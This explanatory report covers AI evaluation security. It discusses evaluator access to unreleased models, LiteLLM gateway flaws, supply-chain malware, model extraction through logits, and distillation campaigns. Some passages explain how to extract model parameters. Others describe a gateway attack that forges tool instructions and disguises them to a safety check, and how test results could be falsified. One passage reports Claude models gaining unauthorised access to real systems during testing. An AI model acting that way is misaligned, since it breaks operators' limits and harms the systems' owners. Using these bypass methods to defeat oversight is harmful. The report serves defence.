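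A key can keep working for much longer after a test than the test itself lasted. The minimum in Charnock and colleagues' AL1 is 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. A key that lasts a year would work for another 337 days, giving a thief about 13 times as long to steal and use it as the test required. A review every three months would reduce the unnecessary period to about 90 days at most, and a key that expired with the test would remove it.

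It isn't clear whether access left over from finished work played a part in the Mythos incident. According to the Bloomberg passages, the person's permission came from contract work they had performed, which could mean past work, but The Next Web describes someone currently employed by a contractor. An expiry date might have prevented the incident if the work had finished, but only a narrower permission would have helped if the work was still going on.

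Access can also continue with everyone's knowledge. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported in June that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, kept access to the Mythos preview after a US export order shut down other versions. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. This was not a breach, but it shows why a developer needs a list of every separate grant of access, since closing one version of a model doesn't necessarily close the others.

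Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically. METR removes people's access when their role changes and uses periodic reviews to catch anything it has missed. But a key that expires during a long agent test can spoil the run. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to have stable access to older models, so that other people can repeat the results after a newer version replaces the one tested. A developer can keep the old model available and still limit access by issuing a new, short-lived key for each approved study.

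A forgotten API key to an unreleased model loses much of its special value once the public can buy access to the same model, but a key to a helpful-only version stays valuable because the public version still refuses harmful requests.

### Whether outside evaluators should have this access

Charnock and colleagues argue for deeper access mainly because weaker access produces false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. There are far more possible prompts than anyone can try, so the result of a query-only test depends heavily on the tester's skill. They cite experiments on openly available models in which altering a model's internals uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. Deeper access can also correct overestimates, because it gives testers more ways to check a surprising result.

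They also argue that testing should be independent. If only the developer can test a model without safeguards, everyone else has to trust its choice of tests and its account of the results. An outside evaluator can repeat the tests and has less reason to leave out embarrassing results.

Evaluators could misuse this access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. Leaked notes on how to get round a filter would help attackers, and log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. An evaluator that works for several developers might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Even when an arrangement is well run, the developer's staff have to spend time setting it up and monitoring it.

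A leak becomes much more likely as more people have access. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak almost inevitable. As a rough calculation, if each of 2,000 people independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. For a team of 20, it would be about 2%. The 0.1% rate is a guess, but the comparison suggests that a small evaluation team adds much less risk than a large partner programme.

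Models without safeguards can also cause security incidents by accident, without anyone stealing an API key to gain access to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside testing. Anthropic had intentionally left the models' cyber safeguards off, and a configuration mistake in the test environment gave the models internet access. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI responded to similar incidents by calling for better shared standards for test environments. Both responses would allow outside testing to continue under stricter conditions.

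Charnock and colleagues consider AL2, which includes log-probabilities and fine-tuning, "clearly within reach" for the leading developers. They expect technical controls and confidentiality agreements to deal with most of the remaining risk. They wrote this in January 2026, before the Mythos incident, but the incident does little to weaken their case for AL2 in particular, because the group reportedly only sent prompts and read answers, which is the most basic kind of access. Charnock and colleagues credit query-only access with "strong security guarantees". That is fair for the model's weights, which stay on the developer's servers, but query-only access gives much less protection against someone using the model's abilities.

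The stronger lesson from Mythos is that a developer's own security doesn't help much if a contractor's login gives access to more than the contractor needs, and that a confidentiality agreement won't stop a thief who never signed it. Developers can therefore reasonably demand good security from evaluators before switching off any safeguards. Refusing all outside access would be harder to justify on these grounds, because the developer needs versions without safeguards for its own tests, and its employees and contractors would still hold keys that someone could steal or misuse.

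## Flaws in testing software and model gateways

If a gateway doesn't enforce the limits on its accounts, an evaluator can lose every provider key even if it gave each researcher only limited access. In 2026 researchers repeatedly found faults of this kind in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI. LiteLLM works with about 140 AI providers, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, and keeps customers' keys in one place, as Braintrust did. Many other AI tools include LiteLLM, so an organisation may depend on it without choosing to install it.

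CVE numbers are standard identifiers for publicly known software flaws. The security company Check Point published an analysis of two flaws in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823, on 13 October 2026. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* quotes Check Point as saying that both belong to "well understood classes of security error" that business software has had for years.

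### Missing permission checks

Programmers often write the permission check separately for each endpoint. If they forget one, the gap can go unnoticed for a long time, because the web page hides the administrators' buttons from other users. Those users would discover the gap only by sending requests directly to the server.

CVE-2026-35029 was a missing permission check in LiteLLM, a model gateway. Only administrators should be able to use the endpoint that changes the gateway's settings, but the server checked only that the caller had signed in. According to OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, an ordinary user could read files on the server, take over more powerful accounts and run their own code. An evaluator's contractor with permission to query one model could have used this flaw to reach the keys for all of them.

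LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.0 by requiring the administrator role. No settings change protected older versions, so operators who couldn't upgrade could only restrict who had a gateway key.

Müller also found the flaw that Check Point described. In *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM*, he dates his discovery to 24 February 2026. He wrote to BerriAI two days later, and the company confirmed on 10 March that it had received his report, after he asked again. It released a patch on 1 April, 34 days after his first message and six months before Check Point published its analysis.

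Attackers have exploited a similar flaw, CVE-2026-42271, in LiteLLM's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. LiteLLM let users test a connection to an MCP server before saving it. If the server ran on the gateway's machine, the test started whatever program the user's request specified. Anyone with an ordinary gateway key could therefore run commands on the machine that held the provider keys. Version 1.83.7 restricts the test to administrators.

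In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were exploiting this flaw and gave federal agencies until 22 June to deal with it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) found no public details of the attacks, but reports that researchers at Horizon3.ai had found a way to exploit the flaw without a gateway key by combining it with a fault in Starlette, the web framework on which LiteLLM is built. Operators therefore could not dismiss the flaw just because they trusted all their users, although nobody has confirmed that attackers combined the two.

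Another LiteLLM flaw resembles the fail-open fault in METR's dashboard. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that an outsider could send a made-up credential to LiteLLM's MCP endpoint. When the normal key check failed, the server fell back on a different login method and let the request through with a blank identity. Version 1.84.0 fixes this. A safer design rejects the request whenever a check fails or can't run, even if that sometimes locks out a legitimate user.

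### Requests redirected to an attacker's server

Some gateways let the caller choose the address that receives a request, which helps researchers test models on private servers. If the gateway adds its stored provider key to such a request, the caller can direct the key to a server they control. This attack is called server-side request forgery because the attacker makes the server send a request on their behalf.

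CVE-2026-59823 allowed any LiteLLM user to steal a model provider's API key without breaking into OpenAI or Anthropic or gaining administrator rights on the gateway. With the key, they could also bypass the gateway's spending limits. Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA* reports that version 1.83.9, released on 17 April, fixed the flaw.

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-6587 Detail* describes an earlier case of this problem, in which a user could send LiteLLM's OpenAI key to an address of their choice. The developers fixed it in version 1.44.8. A third record, CVE-2026-84377, appeared on 2 September 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) attributes the flaw to incomplete checks. LiteLLM inspected only some of the settings that control where a request goes, and it missed the same settings when they appeared in other parts of the request.

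A list of forbidden settings has to be updated every time the program gains a new setting. A safer gateway checks the final destination just before sending a request and attaches a stored key only if that address belongs to the matching provider. This check works however the caller supplied the address. A firewall that lets the gateway connect only to approved providers also protects against mistakes in the code. These restrictions delay researchers somewhat, because they have to ask an administrator before they can test a model at a new address.

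### Files outside the permitted folder

When someone opens a transcript in a testing tool's dashboard, the browser requests a file by name and the server looks for it in the results folder. If the server also follows steps up to a parent folder in the file name, a flaw known as path traversal, the visitor can read other files that the server's account can open, including configuration files with API keys in them.

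To prevent it, the server should work out the full location of the requested file and refuse anything outside the results folder. Running the server under an account that can't read the keys limits the damage if that check fails.

Several flaws in LiteLLM have let users read files they shouldn't have been able to access. CVE-2026-35029 let ordinary users read such files by changing the gateway's settings. In another case, the function for testing a model connection followed references to local files in the caller's request. NVD's *CVE-2026-59819 Detail* states that only administrators and other privileged users could exploit this flaw, and lists 1.83.10-stable as the fixed version. The restriction makes an attack less likely, but permission to manage model connections shouldn't let someone read every confidential transcript on the same machine.

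### Code that arrives with data

Researchers often treat datasets and models as if they contained only data, but some include code that runs when a program loads them. Python's pickle format is a common example. It saves an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call other functions. Loading a hostile pickle file can therefore run an attacker's code before testing begins. A dataset that comes with its own loading script carries the same risk if the harness runs the script.

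The danger is greatest for evaluators who test downloadable models on their own machines using an inference engine, a program that runs a model and serves its answers. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that Oligo Security found unsafe use of pickle in several engines, including vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. These engines accepted pickle data over a network connection that required no login, so an attacker who could reach the connection could run code without persuading anyone to download a file.

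The flaw spread because developers copied code from one another. A file in SGLang carried a note that its code came from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. By November 2025, Nvidia and Modular had fixed their engines, and vLLM had switched to a newer design by default. SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve remained unfixed.

Evaluators can avoid much of this risk by using formats that hold only data, such as JSON for questions and safetensors for model weights. Some models and benchmarks won't work without their own code. An evaluator can read that code before loading it, or load it in a sandbox with no keys or internet access and pass only the results to the main harness.

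### What the severity scores leave out

TechRadar gives a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 for CVE-2026-35029 and 5.3 for CVE-2026-59823. The first score is high because an attacker with an ordinary account could exploit the flaw over a network, without tricking anybody, and then read, change or disable almost anything on the gateway. The second score seems low for a flaw that could let an attacker steal a provider key, which may be the most valuable thing on the server.

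OffSeq's ratings for the very similar CVE-2026-84377 help to explain this. That flaw scores 6.5, with a high rating for loss of confidentiality and none for changes to data or loss of service. The score would be the same whether the leaked key had a $20 limit or gave access to an unreleased model without safeguards. An evaluator should therefore rank flaws by the keys its own gateway holds as well as by the published score.

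Experts also disagree about how to score the same flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives 7.2 to a flaw that LiteLLM's advisory scored at 2.1. The flaw let certain privileged users run their own Python code inside the gateway through a feature for writing custom filters. Red Hat scored it higher because such code could take over the whole gateway process. Red Hat's score is the better guide for an evaluator that lets researchers write filters but doesn't want them to see the keys.

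### When a gateway changes the answers

An intruder who controls a gateway can read and alter the traffic passing through it. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let a user with the default low privileges become an administrator and run code on the server. Obsidian scores the combination 9.9. Its researchers then used a compromised gateway to attack Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

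The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack that used a LiteLLM feature that runs extra code on every request and doesn't appear on the administrators' web page. The added code replaced the model's reply with a forged instruction to use a tool. It also rewrote the information given to a safety check so that the action appeared approved. Better safety training wouldn't have prevented this, because the model never wrote the instruction.

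An intruder with the same access could falsify a test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 80 of 1,000 dangerous prompts, or 8%. Replacing half of those answers with refusals would lower the measured rate to 4%, and the harness would store a complete and apparently normal set of transcripts. No one has reported this happening to an evaluator.

Running the test again through the same gateway wouldn't reveal the change. Sending some requests directly to the provider would help, though answers vary between attempts. The clearest check is to use the identifier that comes with each reply to compare the stored replies with the provider's records, but this is impossible under zero data retention because the provider doesn't keep the replies.

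### Which versions are safe

The table lists six of LiteLLM's confirmed flaws.

| Flaw | Date | Fault | What an attacker needed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-6587 | Disclosed September 2024 | Provider key sent to an address chosen by the user | Ability to send model requests | 1.44.8 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Disclosed April 2026 | No administrator check on the settings endpoint | Any account | 1.83.0 |
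| CVE-2026-42271 | Disclosed April 2026 | No role check on a test that starts programs | Any gateway key, or none if Starlette was also vulnerable | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Fixed April 2026 | Provider key sent to an address chosen by the user | Any gateway key | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Recorded July 2026 | Failed login treated as valid on the MCP endpoint | Network access only | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-84377 | Recorded September 2026 | Provider key sent to an address chosen by the user | Any account | 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 |

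Press reports in October advised readers to install LiteLLM 1.83.9 or later, which was correct for Check Point's two flaws. A team that installed 1.83.9 rather than a later version would still have had the last two flaws in the table and the file-reading flaw fixed in version 1.83.10.

Some versions of LiteLLM numbered above 1.88.6 are still vulnerable to CVE-2026-84377, because LiteLLM maintained several series of releases at once. NixOS's *LiteLLM*, a notice for users of that operating system, lists versions from 1.89.0 up to 1.96.2 as affected, but OffSeq's list includes patched releases within that range, such as 1.89.7. OffSeq has no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw.

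### The malicious packages of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, installing the newest version of LiteLLM could expose users' keys. Attackers had uploaded two malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programmers install software.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They then uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI. The malicious code never appeared in LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so reviewing that source would not have revealed it.

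The added code searched each machine for remote-login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, where the basic Inspect set-up keeps provider keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's but belonged to the attackers. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the code could steal credentials even if nobody used LiteLLM.

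Accounts of how long the packages were available differ widely. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to the quarantine that stopped further downloads. Integrity360, a security company, puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after LiteLLM's starting time. The 40-minute figure is hard to believe because PyPI received its first malware report 79 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM itself tells users to check anything they installed before 16:00 UTC that day, which is the sensible period to use.

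PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions during the 152 minutes they were available. LiteLLM usually has about 1,700 installations a minute, or about 258,000 over that period, so roughly 46% of installations took the newest version automatically. Far fewer organisations were certainly affected than the download count suggests, since automated systems often install the same package many times a day.

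Some evaluation teams would have installed LiteLLM through another tool. Integrity360 lists MLflow and Opik, which teams use to track and evaluate models, among the packages that install it. A researcher who had never heard of LiteLLM could have lost provider keys by setting up one of these packages on 24 March.

LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with all its components, was safe because it specified the exact version of each component. The company replaced its publishing credentials, hired Google's Mandiant to investigate and released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. Its staff and an outside firm, Veria Labs, found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions.

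Users who had run a malicious version had to upgrade, assume every credential on the machine had been stolen, and replace them all. An evaluator in the middle of a large test might have to stop the run, ask several developers for new keys, and explain to each of them what the old keys could access.

### Waiting for updates or installing them quickly

PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version of every package together with a checksum, a short code computed from the package's contents. The installer rejects any package whose checksum doesn't match. An evaluation environment locked to LiteLLM 1.82.6 would not have installed the two malicious releases. Lock files also help evaluators repeat benchmark results, which can change when a scoring package changes.

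PyPI also suggests a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. Three days would have been long enough in March, when volunteers and PyPI's staff identified the malware within hours.

Waiting to install a new release is dangerous when it fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. SC Media reports that attackers exploited a different LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure. The flaw let them extract secrets from the gateway's database without logging in. A strict three-day cooldown would have left an evaluator exposed for at least a day and a half after the attacks began.

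PyPI recommends combining the cooldown with a scanner that looks for known flaws and lets security fixes through at once. This is good advice, but somebody has to watch for the warnings. Until an urgent fix is in place, a small evaluator can also take the gateway off the public internet, which stops most outsiders without changing any software.

### Default settings

Many of these flaws matter much less if strangers can't connect to the server. A program can listen only on the machine's loopback address, which other computers can't reach, or on all its network connections. Listening on all of them makes it easy for a team to share a dashboard, but on a rented cloud machine it may also open the dashboard to the whole internet unless a firewall blocks outside access.

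A tool that accepts connections from across a network needs a proper login, and a default password is a poor substitute. In September 2026, the security company Wiz found that nearly one in ten publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways still accepted the default key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). An attacker could get into those gateways without exploiting any flaw. Requiring owners to choose a new key before the gateway starts would prevent this and add a minute to installation.

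Government-built tools need the same checks. Before sharing a Dioptra or Moonshot server with colleagues, an evaluator should confirm which network addresses it listens on, whether it requires a login and whether a stranger could create an account. Trying to connect from an outside machine without credentials is more reliable than reading the configuration file, because a container or cloud firewall can change which connections get through.

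## Copying a model through its API

Even an API with no flaws in its code leaks a little information about the model with every answer. With enough answers, an outsider can sometimes work out some of the model's parameters, such as its weights, or train a second model to behave like it. Researchers call both model extraction. Recovering parameters usually requires numerical scores, but training an imitation requires only ordinary text, so a provider that withholds the scores can block the first without preventing the second.

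### Solving for a simple model

Logistic regression is a basic statistical model that a bank might use to estimate whether a payment is fraudulent. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability p. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b the constant. If an API returns p, the caller can compute the left-hand side, which leaves a linear equation in w and b. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

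Take a model with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, values that the attacker doesn't know. Three queries reveal them:

| Input | p returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The attacker can now predict the model's answer to any other input without paying for a fourth query. For (1, 1), the total is 1.5 and the probability is 0.818.

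Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that attackers could copy models through the APIs of the commercial services of the time. They trained models in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. Copying their logistic regressions took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. Copying a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters almost perfectly, using 11,125 queries. The amount of data used to train a model did not affect the cost of copying it.

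Returning less detail makes a model harder to copy accurately but does not prevent copying. If the API in the example rounded to one decimal place, the attacker would see 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 and compute weights of about 1.8 and −0.8. The copy would then predict 0.80 for (1, 1) instead of 0.82. If the API returned only "yes" or "no", the attacker could search for the point where the answer changes. Between (0, 0) and (0, 1), it changes at (0, 0.5), so w₂ = −2b. The attacker could locate that point to within a thousandth by halving the interval ten times. Attacks of this kind matched the target on more than 99% of inputs in Tramèr and colleagues' tests, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

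### What a language model's scores reveal

Nobody can solve for a whole language model this way, because it has billions of parameters and many layers that are not linear. Its last step is linear, though. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h, whose length is called the hidden width. It then multiplies h by a matrix W to get the logits, one for every token in its vocabulary:

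z = Wh

A model may compute scores for 100,000 vocabulary tokens from a hidden vector of only a few thousand numbers.

Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might produce these values:

| Prompt | h, which the caller can't see | z, which the API returns |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
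| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The third output equals the second minus the first. Every further output will also be some combination of A and B, so the caller learns that the hidden width is two. The caller also learns that the third score is always the sum of the first two and that the fourth is twice the first minus the second, so two scores are enough to calculate the rest. But the caller can't determine W itself, because many changes, such as doubling W and halving h, would give the same logits.

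To find a real model's hidden width, the attacker collects more outputs than the width could plausibly be and counts the independent directions among them. Rounding errors obscure the count, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much of the data lies along each direction. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports a count of 2,047 for an open model with a hidden width of 2,048.

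Commercial APIs did not return the full list of logits, but an attacker could work out the gaps between them using two features of OpenAI's API. It returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it let customers set a logit bias, which is a number added to a chosen token's logit. Adding a large bias to four unlikely tokens pushed them into the top five alongside the model's original top token. For example, if the top token has a logit of 6 and another token has −3, a bias of 10 raises the second token to 7. The API then returns log-probabilities of about −0.3 for the second token and −1.3 for the original top token. Subtracting the bias from the difference of 1 gives −9, the true gap between the two logits. At four tokens per request, covering a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests to recover the full list for one prompt.

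Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to attack five models it was selling in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed every hidden dimension they found and asked them not to publish two.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
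| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness, which they describe in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the count. From that they inferred a model of around 7 billion parameters, or more if it uses only some of them for each token. The measurement sets an upper limit on the width, but the parameter count is a guess that depends on the width being 4,096.

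These attacks recovered very little of each model. In LLaMA 7B, for example, the final layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. They mainly wanted to show that someone could extract at least some exact parameters from a commercial language model.

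OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, but some of the weakness remained. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), OpenAI's API still allowed a logit bias and returned the log-probability of the most likely token. A caller can search for the smallest bias that makes another token the most likely. That bias equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, and twenty requests narrow it from a range of 100 to about 0.0001. The paper's method uses such log-probabilities to recover hidden prompts, the instructions that a company adds before a customer's text.

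### Attempts to recover more

Later work has extended these attacks more in theory than in practice. Most language models rescale h to a fixed length before the final step, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches that sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that an attacker who finds the exact ellipse learns much of what the 2024 attacks left ambiguous about the final layer.

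The number of outputs needed to find the ellipse grows with the square of the model's hidden width, and the price grows with roughly the cube. Finlayson and colleagues put the cost at $1,056 for babbage-002, about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. By a rough extrapolation, computing the ellipse from those outputs with their software would then take thousands of years. Their successful test was on a model with a million parameters.

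*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) instead examined scores over whole sequences of tokens. When these scores are arranged in a table with a row for every opening text and a column for every possible continuation, the table also has far fewer independent directions than its size suggests. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this structure, at least approximately, by querying its logits. This goes further than recovering one layer, since the result imitates the whole model. However, the algorithm needs the scores of all possible next tokens, and most commercial APIs show at most 20.

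How much does such a limit hide? Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, derived an exact answer for a single output. If an API shows the K highest logits out of a vocabulary of V, the hidden tokens can together hold any share of the probability from zero up to

U = (V − K)·e^τ / (Z + (V − K)·e^τ)

where τ is the lowest logit shown and Z is the sum of e^z over those shown. With four tokens and visible logits of 2 and 1, Z is about 10.1 and the hidden pair could hold anything up to 35%. For a small open model with a vocabulary of 151,936, the average upper limit was 91% when the API showed 20 scores. If the API returns log-probabilities instead of raw logits, as most do, the caller can add up the visible share and knows exactly how much is missing. That was 17.6% on average in the same test.

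### Training a copy on the answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When a competitor does it without permission, it is a form of extraction, and most leading developers forbid it in their terms.

The distiller first writes prompts that cover the desired skill, perhaps 50,000 programming problems, and collects several answers to each from the teacher. A filter then discards bad answers, for instance by running the code and keeping only programs that pass their tests. The student trains on the prompts and the remaining answers until it tends to produce similar text. The distiller can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts, and reward the student for high marks. The distiller never learns the teacher's weights. The student may differ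 from the teacher in size and design, and may share its programming skill while being much weaker in medicine.

Nie and colleagues compared distillation with copying from scores. As the teacher, they used a small Qwen model and trained it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raising its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. The student started as the same model before this training. Learning from the teacher's top scores on the problems recovered 12% of the accuracy gain, and learning from all its scores recovered 56%. Training on the teacher's written solutions recovered 96%, reaching an accuracy of about 43%.

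The student trained on all the scores matched the teacher's probabilities almost exactly but gained only about half of the skill. Its training data showed which token the teacher would favour at each point in the problems, but included no complete solutions written by the teacher. The experiment used tiny models derived from the same earlier model, so the percentages may not apply to a competitor copying a leading model. The ranking still suggests that hiding scores is weak protection, since the most effective method used only ordinary answers.

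### The campaigns reported in 2026

In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI also wrote, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, that Chinese developers had moved on from collecting chains of thought to multi-stage pipelines that included data cleaning and training on preferences.

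Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many accounts to pass as ordinary customers.

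Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies bought access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Some of the requests attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and others asked it to grade answers against a rubric. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

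Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming the companies. Its evidence included IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. These claims are specific enough to take seriously, but Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check them. The reseller also mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and Anthropic does not explain how it separated them when counting requests.

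By September, Anthropic had accused seven companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, more than nine times the February total, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). ClawBeat was summarising another outlet's report, so the figure is second-hand. According to the same summary, the companies also used stolen API keys, bought transcripts of other people's conversations and secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude.

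The US government made similar accusations in an advisory of 8 September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It described billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The routes it listed were developers' own APIs, cloud providers, the transfer stations that also resell stolen access, and premium subscriptions shared among teams of programmers.

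CNN asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI about Anthropic's claims, but its report, Liu (2026), *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, includes no answer from any of them. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations either. Martindale (2026), *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China's government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. That warning was a response to possible sanctions and doesn't settle whether the requests took place.

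How far distillation explains the success of Chinese models is much less certain. The agencies call it the "core" of the companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure its role in China's wider AI sector. A count of exchanges can't show what a student model would have achieved without them. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the campaigns' importance, because it used them to argue for chip export controls that it already supported. Computer Weekly adds that many people have accused the same American developers of training on other people's work without permission.

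### Why tests look like distillation

According to Anthropic, the typical signs of distillation are a huge volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. Most large evaluations would show the same signs.

| Feature | In the reported campaigns | In an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Variations on one prompt, tens of thousands of times | One template for every question in a benchmark |
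| Subject | Coding, tool use and reasoning | Often the same |
| Reasoning | Requests to write out the steps behind an answer | Requests for reasoning, to see how the model reached an answer |
| Grading | Claude marks answers against a rubric | A model marks answers against a rubric |
| New releases | Traffic moves to the new model within a day | Testing moves to the new model as soon as possible |
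| Accounts | Hundreds or thousands, some sharing payment methods | Usually a few, in the evaluator's name |

Evaluation and copying can also involve similar numbers of requests. A single agent evaluation can make 200,000, more than the about 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. The stored results are close to a finished training set, since the harness has already paired each prompt with an answer and marked whether it was right. Nie and colleagues trained their student models using GSM8K, which many evaluators use as a benchmark.

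Repeated questions are one sign that someone is evaluating a model rather than distilling it. An evaluator might ask 500 questions ten times each to get a precise score, while a distiller making the same 5,000 requests would usually prefer to ask a different question each time. But some distillers collect several answers to each question and keep the best, and some evaluators generate thousands of new questions to avoid reusing leaked ones.

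The number of accounts separates distillers from evaluators more reliably, because rate limits force distillers to spread their requests across many accounts. If an ordinary account can send 5,000 requests a day, someone who wants 150,000 answers within a day needs 30 accounts. A provider can look for links between them, since they may share a payment card, start work at the same moment or send similar prompts. An evaluator's account with a limit of 200,000 requests a day could collect the same answers alone in 18 hours. The higher limit saves a distiller time and removes the evidence of coordination that might have exposed the campaign.

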